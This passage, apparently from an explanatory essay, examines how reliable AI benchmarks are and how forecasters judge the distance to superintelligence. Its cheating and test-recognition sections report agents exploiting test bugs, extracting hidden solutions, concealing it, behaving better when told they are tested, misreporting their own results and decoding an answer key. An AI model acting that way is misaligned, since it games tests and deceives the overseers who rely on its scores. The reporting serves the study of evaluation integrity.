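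Overly strict tests lower the score of a model that works out its own fix, but a model that remembers the original fix can pass them. OpenAI therefore recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, which has longer and more realistic tasks. The best score on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* then estimated that about 30% of these tasks were broken too, and withdrew the recommendation.

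Some faulty tasks in SWE-Bench Pro let incomplete work pass. The engineers who reviewed it judged 249 of its 731 tasks broken, leaving 482 sound ones. The top model's score of 80.3% means about 587 passes, so it must have passed at least 105 tasks that the engineers considered broken. By the lower count from OpenAI's agent-assisted review, it passed at least 56 broken tasks.

Even a sound question can give a misleading result if a model can answer only the familiar version. Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues at Apple tested this in *GSM-Symbolic* (2024) by altering school mathematics problems. In one, a boy picks kiwis on three days, and the researchers added that five of the kiwis were smaller than average. This doesn't change the total, but some models subtracted the five. Irrelevant details like this lowered accuracy by up to 65%. The models tested date from 2024, and the weaker ones had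 the largest drops, so current frontier models would probably lose much less.

### Code that passes its tests but is not fit to use

SWE-bench tasks are also tidier than most programming. The original human fixes in METR's sample changed only about 17 lines of code on average, and a program checks whether a patch succeeds. In a real project, a maintainer reads the patch and decides whether to merge it into the official code.

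METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) measured how much this difference matters. Four maintainers from three of the benchmark's projects reviewed 296 patches by five AI models without knowing who or what had written them. They also reviewed 47 human patches that the projects had already accepted, and approved only 68% of them. METR therefore divided each model's approval rate by 0.68, so a model with 34% of its patches approved would score 50%.

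Even after this adjustment, the models' merge rates were about 24 percentage points below their automatic scores. About half the patches that passed the tests were not good enough to merge. Some were just badly written, but others failed to fix the bug or broke other parts of the program. *Are LLMs not getting better* expresses the same gap as a time horizon, with the 50% horizon falling from 50 minutes to 8 minutes when a maintainer must approve the patch.

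The agents had only one attempt, while human programmers usually revise their work after a review. METR thinks better instructions could fix many of the problems. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025. FrontierCode, a benchmark from the AI company Cognition, covers later models and also tests whether a maintainer would merge the code. According to The Context's *FrontierCode* (2026), the best model in June, Claude Opus 4.8, scored 13.4% on the hardest of the benchmark's three task sets and 51.8% on the set where it did best. These tasks may also be harder to solve, so the stricter standard may not be the only reason for the low scores.

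### Cheating

Agents can also pass a test without doing the task, by exploiting the scoring rule or finding the answer. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)* found such cheating in at least 16% of runs scored as successful on tasks that take people more than eight hours. At that rate, an agent that appeared to succeed at half of these tasks would have actually completed at most 42% of them.

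Cheating can make some models' scores almost meaningless. METR (2026) detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with its standard harness. The model exploited bugs in the test environment, extracted hidden solutions and tried to conceal what it had done, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*. Its time horizon was 11.3 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR treated the cheating.

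Many agents look up the answer. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), a survey by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes a check by the software company Cursor of 731 runs by Claude Opus 4.8 on SWE-Bench Pro. An AI auditor judged that the model had retrieved a known solution in 63% of its successful runs. It might have solved some of those tasks anyway, but there is no way to tell how many from the score. Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark after models copied solutions from the projects' histories, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*.

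How much cheating testers find depends on how thoroughly they check. One earlier audit of a cybersecurity benchmark found cheating in 0.3% of the logs. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, audited every run by 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks. The models passed 41.5% of the tasks on average, but only 26.1% without cheating. Cheating fell sharply when the instructions listed forbidden methods and threatened automatic failure, though eight models still passed some tasks by cheating.

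Newer models differ widely in how often they cheat. The security company Gray Swan ran agents through 25 scenarios that offered a chance to cheat. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, reports a cheating rate of 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. The rate was 4.1% for both Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, according to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026). With differences this large, unaudited scores might even rank two models in the wrong order.

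### Models that recognise a test

A low cheating rate may mean that a model is honest, or that it noticed someone was checking. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) tested models on a task with a tempting shortcut, with and without a sentence stating that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Adding the sentence reduced Fable 5.2's cheating from 34% of runs to 7%, but Fable 5.1's only from 57% to 53%.

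This was a few days' work on a single task, and peralice calls it very tentative. But it raises doubts about how far a model's good behaviour in tests carries over to ordinary use. In a wider set of tasks, Fable 5.2 sometimes misreported the numbers in its own code. This made correct reports of cheating look like errors by the grader, so the model at first seemed almost perfectly honest.

A model can also score higher on a test of ability by recognising that it is being tested. MIRI describes how Claude Opus 4.6 worked out that it was taking BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure information online, and looked for the answer key. Anthropic documented two runs in which the model found and decoded the answers and 16 in which it tried and failed. Two successes are too few to change the overall score much, but a more capable model could succeed far more often.

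### Choosing which results to publish

Developers can also inflate scores without the model cheating. On Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard, users vote for the better of two anonymous answers. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) reported that some large developers had tested many private versions of a model there and published only the best result. Meta tested 27 versions before it released Llama 4.

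Picking the best of many noisy scores tends to give an inflated score, even if no version is better than the others. If 27 versions were equally good and each score had a random error with a standard deviation of 10 points, the best score would be about 20 points too high on average. On the leaderboard's scale, a 20-point lead means winning about 53% of direct comparisons instead of 50%.

LMArena, which runs the leaderboard, replied that any developer could submit as many versions as it liked, and that this testing helps developers find the version people prefer. It also objected that the researchers' simulation treated all versions as equally good. The objection is fair, because a developer with 27 different versions may find one that really is better. New votes on the released version would separate luck from quality, because luck in the first round of votes doesn't carry over to the second.

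Developers can also have a say in what outside testers publish. METR disclosed that it needed approval from OpenAI's communications and legal staff to publish its report on GPT-5.6 Sol, because OpenAI had shared sensitive information. They approved the report, although its result was unflattering.

### Whether a test measures what its name suggests

A test can also measure the wrong ability. Psychologists say a test has construct validity if it measures the ability it is supposed to measure. A vocabulary quiz, for example, may be an accurate measure of vocabulary but a poor measure of intelligence. Similarly, SWE-bench measures whether small patches pass tests, but software engineering includes much more.

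In *Measuring What Matters* (2025), Bean, Kearns and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 language model benchmarks from leading conferences. Many of the benchmarks were meant to measure abstract qualities such as reasoning or safety, for which researchers have no agreed definition. Only 16% used statistical tests or uncertainty estimates to compare models. Without these, readers can't tell whether a two-point lead is due to chance, let alone whether it reflects better reasoning.

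The problem is worse for the work that would matter most to a superintelligence. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, points out that workplace tasks often depend on one another, their goals change along the way, and people may disagree about whether the result is good. Longer tasks have more of these complications, so tests of them tend to leave out more of the real work.

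### Why scores cannot show the distance to superintelligence

Even a perfectly valid test might show only which system is better, not by how much. If one student scores 6 out of 10 on a mathematics exam and another scores 4, the first is probably better at mathematics, but Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that it would be absurd to call that student 50% better. Measuring the size of a gap requires an interval scale, on which every step represents the same gain, as on a thermometer. Lewis argues that nobody has such a scale for AI ability.

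Combining many benchmarks doesn't provide one. The Epoch Capabilities Index gives each model an ability C and each benchmark a difficulty D, and assumes that they determine the score through an S-shaped curve:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

Here α is how sharply the benchmark separates models. If α is 1, a model one unit above the benchmark's difficulty scores 73%, one two units above scores 88%, and one three units above scores 95%. A rise from 50% to 73% therefore counts as the same gain in ability as a rise from 88% to 95%.

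The data don't establish that these gains are equal. A straight line, cut off at the top and bottom, fits the benchmark results about as well, with both versions explaining 86 to 87% of the variation. On the straight line, the first rise is more than three times the second. GPT-4 and Claude Fable 5.2 are 48 points apart on the index, but that gap doesn't show how many more points superintelligence would require, or whether the next 48 would be harder to gain.

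Time horizons use real units, but it makes little sense to treat each extra minute as an equal gain in ability. Claude Opus 4.6's horizon was more than twice that of Opus 4.5, which came out about three months earlier. If each extra minute meant the same gain, that one update would be a bigger advance than everything from the first computers to Opus 4.5. Lewis suggests that the time people need for a task grows exponentially with its difficulty. Exponentially growing horizons would then fit steady growth in ability.

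Lewis suspects that the index and the time horizon, which both show faster progress since 2024, may share a distortion, in which case their agreement is not independent confirmation. Testers introduced many mathematics, coding and reasoning benchmarks at about the time developers released models trained to reason, and these benchmarks seem to separate models more sharply than older benchmarks do. In METR's set of tasks, progress sped up at about the point where models moved from tasks lasting seconds to longer ones, which may also separate models more sharply. Lewis calls the evidence for this explanation far from conclusive, and progress may really have sped up.

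Superintelligence would still be recognisable under this argument. To meet the Google DeepMind bar, a system has to do better than a large group of experts, and checking this requires only ranking the system against them. But we can't convert a model's position below the bar into a percentage of the way there. For example, the 18 doublings between a week's work and a software company's output measure a gap in working time, and nobody knows how difficult each doubling would be.

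Lewis thinks the least bad measure is economic results, such as what people pay for a model or how many jobs it replaces, because people care about these directly. But these results are slow to appear and depend on how quickly companies change the way they work.

### When scores are too low

Some tests understate what models can do, often because the setup doesn't bring out their full ability. The choice of setup alone changed GPT-6.2 Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3 by 30 points. *You’re gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* criticizes METR for not testing models in Claude Code or Codex, the harnesses that many programmers use. METR now lists both among the harnesses it chooses from, so that criticism seems out of date.

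Errors in a benchmark can hide progress among the strongest models by limiting their scores. About 6.5% of the questions in MMLU, a multiple-choice test from 2020, contain errors, so a model can't score much above 93% by answering correctly. Lee gives scores of 86.4% for GPT-4 in 2023 and 90.2% for GPT-4.1 in 2025, so two years of progress appears as a gain of less than four points. Errors in Humanity's Last Exam also lowered the scores of strong models.

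METR's estimates become unstable when too few of its tasks are hard enough to challenge a model. METR's Joel Becker told Lee that adding or removing a single task could have changed the first estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 from 14.5 hours to about 8 or 20. Harder tasks would help, but timing people on them is expensive. METR pays programmers at least $50 an hour, so one attempt at a 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000, and METR usually wants about four attempts per task.

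A small budget has a similar effect to weak elicitation. If an agent reaches its limit on time or text just before it finishes, the run usually counts as a failure. METR therefore checks whether each model's text limit was high enough.

These errors don't reliably cancel out, and no fixed correction can make published scores accurate, because the errors affect models differently. Contamination raises the score of a model that has seen the questions, strict tests lower the score of one that hasn't, and a poor harness may suit one company's models better than another's.

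### What a score needs to count as evidence

Suppose a company announces that its new model solves 80% of the tasks in a coding benchmark. To treat that as evidence of competence, a reader would need several other pieces of information:

- **The conditions.** The company should name the exact model, harness and budget, and state how many attempts and how many versions it tried before choosing the result.
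- **An audit of the successes.** Someone should read the records of successful runs and publish the score with and without cheating.
- **Fresh tasks.** The model should do about as well on private tasks written after its training data ended, and on altered versions of the old ones.
- **An error rate.** Experts should check a random sample of all the tasks. OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified covered only those that a model often failed, so it would have missed tasks that were too easy to pass.
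- **A human baseline under the same rules.** Without the 68% approval rate for human patches, the gap in METR's study would have looked like 35 points instead of 24.
- **A result from real work.** For code, this could be the share of patches that maintainers merge and still keep six months later.

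## Will the weaker domains catch up?

Current models do best where a computer can check the answer, and researchers disagree about whether other domains will catch up. Some expect progress to stay concentrated in code and mathematics, because developers train models by trial and error, which needs quick, automatic feedback. Others expect skills to carry over to other domains, and think AI will soon do enough AI research to close the remaining gaps. The two groups' forecasts differ by more than a decade.

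### Why training depends on quick feedback

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, a program scores each attempt, and training makes the steps that led to success more likely. A computer that runs ten-minute coding exercises one after another gets more than 50,000 results a year, while a company that tests a five-year plan gets one result after five years. In an interview with the mathematics educator Grant Sanderson, the AI podcast host Patel discussed conceptual breakthroughs as an extreme case, since confirming the value of one can take a century.

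This explanation fits METR's November tests, in which models did worse at judgement than at coding. According to Newsroom America, the computer scientist Sayash Kapoor said he was not surprised that models fall short on open-ended tasks.

Three AI researchers discussed the limits of this training in September, in the episode *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026). John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, said that reinforcement learning also makes models' output less varied. Models reuse the same themes and character names in fiction, so training that helps with mathematics may make their fiction duller. 张 summarises the conversation for a Chinese financial news site in *我们距离RSI还有多远？*.

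Charlie O'Neill, who leads model training at the company Baseten, distinguished research with a measurable target from open-ended science, where nobody can state the target beforehand. He gave the origin of the GPT models as an example of open-ended science. DeepMind was trying to reach general intelligence through games when Alec Radford of OpenAI chose to train a model to predict the next word in large amounts of text. O'Neill attributed that choice to human intuition, because no existing score would have led to it.

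### The argument that progress will spread

Earlier in 2026, Patel would have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away, but revised that forecast on 13 November in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026). Patel now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, possibly within months, and to be at least as good as the best experts in every field by 2030, plausibly as early as 2027. Matching the best experts is a lower standard than Google DeepMind's, which requires outperforming large groups of experts.

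Progress in mathematics was a major reason. The philosopher Toby Ord had written of current AI systems that there is "very little evidence that they can ask powerful questions". Patel replied that AI had solved a famous problem about fluid flow without that ability. The ability may matter even less in AI research, since companies mainly want methods that make training more efficient, whether or not anyone understands why they work. Trying thousands of ideas could therefore be more valuable there than in mathematics.

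In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) accepts that current models are worse than people at almost everything. Patel argues that AI will discover better learning methods and that such methods work in many domains, not that skill at coding turns directly into skill at negotiation. Researchers built the transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, to improve translation, and it now also generates images. They developed reasoning models on school mathematics and simple coding problems, and people now use these models for many other tasks.

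Patel and Jerry Han, a student at Princeton, also compared training data and model architectures from 2019 to 2026. Better data explained more of the progress in pre-training, the stage in which a model learns to predict large amounts of text, than better architectures did. Most of the improvement in data came from filtering text and generating synthetic text, which machine-learning researchers can do without being experts in the subjects the text covers.

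Earlier results give some support to this view. Models have improved at false-belief tests and can out-argue champion debaters in writing, although no test of either skill is as reliable as a proof checker. Anthropic has reported large gains on loosely specified coding tasks. Judgement therefore seems to be improving, at least where a person can recognise a good result.

Cindy Wu, one of Patel's critics, objected that most of the work lies in first defining a measure of progress that models cannot game. Patel suggested several measures, including how well a model predicts text it has not seen and how quickly it masters an unfamiliar video game. But GPT-6.2 Astra has mastered the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3 and still often misjudges what its users want. Progress on such measures can greatly raise general ability while leaving it very uneven.

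### The AI Futures Project's forecasts

The AI Futures Project, known for its AI 2027 scenario, made the most aggressive of these forecasts on 10 November. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) think a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down. They define this as AI good enough that a company would rather rely on it entirely for research than employ the world's best human researchers without AI. They give a 35 to 65% chance that AI will be better than top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

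Their main reason was METR's estimate that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI. They calculate that AI alone has made progress 1.7 times as fast. In August, even the most aggressive version of their own model had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November. They then compared several ways of making the forecast:

| Method | Arrival of a superhuman AI researcher |
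|---|---|
| Full model, keeping only the runs that match METR's estimate | February 2027 (median) |
| Extending the recent improvement in research judgement | July or September 2027 |
| Extending the automation of Anthropic's research tasks | late 2027 |
| Extending staff's own estimates of how much AI helps them | mid-2028 |

These methods are not independent, because most rely on data about Anthropic. All except the full model also assume that a recent trend will continue without further acceleration or new obstacles.

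The group's earlier forecasts have erred in both directions. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that measured progress had reached about 65% of the pace in the group's scenario, a figure the authors later raised to about 75%. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) brought forward the forecasts for an AI so useful that a company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using it for coding. Kokotajlo's median moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him so much that he lowered his estimate of the 80% time horizon such a system would need, from three years to one. A forecast can therefore change substantially because the forecaster has revised the capability he thinks is required.

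### Doubts about an intelligence explosion

Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, expects a much longer wait, with a median of 2040 for full automation (Patel, 2026, *AI researchers debate what we should do next*). He sees about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029, while Daniel Kokotajlo puts the chance above 50%.

Kokotajlo and Erdil disagree mainly about whether AI can keep improving itself without more computing power or outside data. Kokotajlo expects automated research to remove weaknesses such as the need for enormous amounts of training data. Erdil doesn't think there is enough evidence that each improvement would keep leading to another. Still, his AGI forecast seems to have shortened too, from the figure of about three decades he gave in a 2025 interview with Patel.

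Naam (2026), in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, estimates that the self-improvement loop would have to be five to ten times stronger just to sustain itself. A simple model shows what that could mean. Suppose each gain in ability helps AI produce a further gain r times as large, and so on:

total gain = 1 + r + r² + … = 1 / (1 − r)

The formula holds only when r is below 1, and the loop becomes self-sustaining only if r reaches 1. If the loop is five to ten times too weak to sustain itself, r is between 0.1 and 0.2, and self-improvement adds only 11 to 25% to the original gain.

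Smith (2026), in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, lists Naam's main reasons: AI can automate only short pieces of research, each advance speeds up research less than the last, and steady progress needs exponentially more money and computing power. Naam also saw no sign in September that progress was accelerating.

METR's November estimate weakens that last point but doesn't refute the rest. AI could make research 1.7 times as fast and r could still be below 1, if new ideas become harder to find as AI gets better at finding them. Smith also cites Luis Garicano and Alex Imas, who found that AI progress has accelerated but that each unit of progress takes more resources than the one before. Naam wants better data and concedes that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI.

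Even a strong self-improvement loop might not change ordinary work at once. Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, takes self-improvement seriously but argues that no laboratory milestone will suddenly put everyone out of work. Beren Millidge, the third researcher in Patel's September discussion, thought AI might excel on every benchmark and still fail to cross the gap between simulations and the real world.

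### Four pathways to superintelligence

Genewein and colleagues describe four pathways from AGI to superintelligence, which could operate at the same time. They do not match the pathways to particular domains, but results so far suggest which gaps each might close:

| Pathway | Gaps it might close | Gaps it might leave |
|---|---|---|
| More computing power, data and larger models | factual knowledge, and problems that need many attempts | slow experiments, choosing good questions |
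| New methods | memory, learning after training, spatial reasoning, perhaps new concepts | trust and leadership that people can judge only over years |
| Many cooperating agents | software and research too large for one agent | judgement that every agent lacks |
| Self-improvement | any skill that better learning methods can teach | work where nobody can measure improvement, and slow experiments |

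The first pathway is the easiest to project. Genewein and colleagues estimate that each year hardware provides 1.5 times as much computing per dollar, investment grows 2.5-fold, and better algorithms cut the computing power needed for the same work to a third. Multiplying the three gives about 11-fold annual growth in effective computing power, which they round down to tenfold. This growth would allow many more attempts at a proof, but it wouldn't help a model judge which theorems are worth proving.

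New methods are the hardest to predict but the most likely to fix the weaknesses that Hendrycks and colleagues found in memory. Developers already try to update models from experience. According to O'Neill, a model given hundreds of small updates based on worked examples starts to lose general abilities it learned earlier. Reinforcement learning changes the weights less, so it avoids much of this forgetting but also adds little new knowledge.

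Groups of agents could divide work as companies do. Human groups benefit partly because their members know different things, whereas today's agents are often copies of one model with different instructions. Genewein and colleagues think such groups gain mostly from working in parallel. That helps with a large program that can be split into parts, but not with tasks that need judgement every copy lacks.

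AI can improve itself by redesigning its own code and chips, producing tools and data that later models learn from, or organising groups of agents so efficiently that the savings pay for more agents. AI systems doing research could help even without exceeding human ability, because they could be fast and numerous, though they would still have to wait for large experiments to finish.

### What could slow progress

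Genewein and colleagues list seven possible obstacles and consider the size of each an open question:

- **Data.** High-quality text may run out this decade. Models can generate their own practice material where a simulator or checker exists, so a shortage would probably hurt judgement and social intelligence more than mathematics.
- **Money and resources.** Growth in chips, energy and investment may become too expensive, unless AI earns enough to pay for it.
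- **Limits of neural networks.** Today's methods may never produce AGI, even with further additions.
- **Harder research.** Keeping up the historical growth in chip performance takes about 18 times as many researchers as in the 1970s. But if effective computing power grows tenfold a year, a company could run 18 times as many AI researchers at the same cost after about 15 months.
- **The abstraction barrier.** If models cannot form new concepts from raw data, experimental science will suffer most.
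- **Evaluation.** Developers lack tests of general ability above human level, so they may be unable to tell whether a change is an improvement.
- **Deliberate slowdown.** Accidents or public opposition could lead governments to restrict development, though competition between countries works against this.

The evaluation problem matters most for whether the weak domains catch up, because training needs a reliable score. Even mathematics is vulnerable if the proof checker is faulty. Genewein and colleagues describe a simulated conference where agents had to prove increasingly hard conjectures. One agent found a bug that let it replace a problem with a trivial one, and others copied the trick. Some agents objected, tried to alert the organisers and staged a boycott, but they could not stop the cheating. In business strategy there is no proof to inspect, so people might not notice that training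 was rewarding the wrong thing.

### Extending the time-horizon trend

One way to estimate the remaining distance is to extend METR's time-horizon trend to the Google DeepMind bar. Twenty thousand experts who each work 2,000 hours a year for ten years put in 400 million hours. In May 2026, METR could measure horizons reliably up to about 16 hours:

20,000 × 2,000 × 10 = 400 million hours

log₂(400 million / 16) ≈ 25 doublings

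25 × 3.6 months = 90 months

At the latest reported pace, the horizon would reach the combined work of those experts in about seven and a half years, in late 2033. The date is almost the same if the projection starts from the working week that models reached in November.

The projected date depends much more on the doubling time than on the starting horizon. ErnestScribbler calculated that a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, which would change the date by only about four months. But at METR's (2026) long-run doubling time of 196 days, the same 25 doublings would take more than 13 years.

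This is not a forecast. Like a software company's output, the experts' work is done in parallel rather than as one long task, and each of the 20,000 experts works for at most ten years, or 20,000 hours. If agents could divide the work and combine the results as well as people do, a horizon of 20,000 hours might be enough, which would take about ten doublings, or three years. If all the work could be split into week-long tasks, the present horizon would be long enough. Nobody knows where real research falls between these two cases.

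The trend also covers mainly software tasks, at a 50% success rate. If the time horizon at 80% success is still about a tenth as long, reaching the same task length at that rate would take another year. More doublings of the time horizon on software tasks would not show that a system could mediate a civil war or run a clinical trial.

Finally, doublings could get faster if AI speeds up its own development, or slower if costs rise. Twenty-five doublings would take less than three years if each took 10% less time than the one before, and more than 29 years if each took 10% longer. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) write in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that people strongly disagree about how far the trend will accelerate, and that it is unclear whether any finite horizon would mean full automation of coding.

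Difficulty may not rise evenly with task length either. Nguyen and Fithian found a range of short tasks over which difficulty barely rises with length, and METR has no tasks long enough to show whether the same happens among projects that take months.
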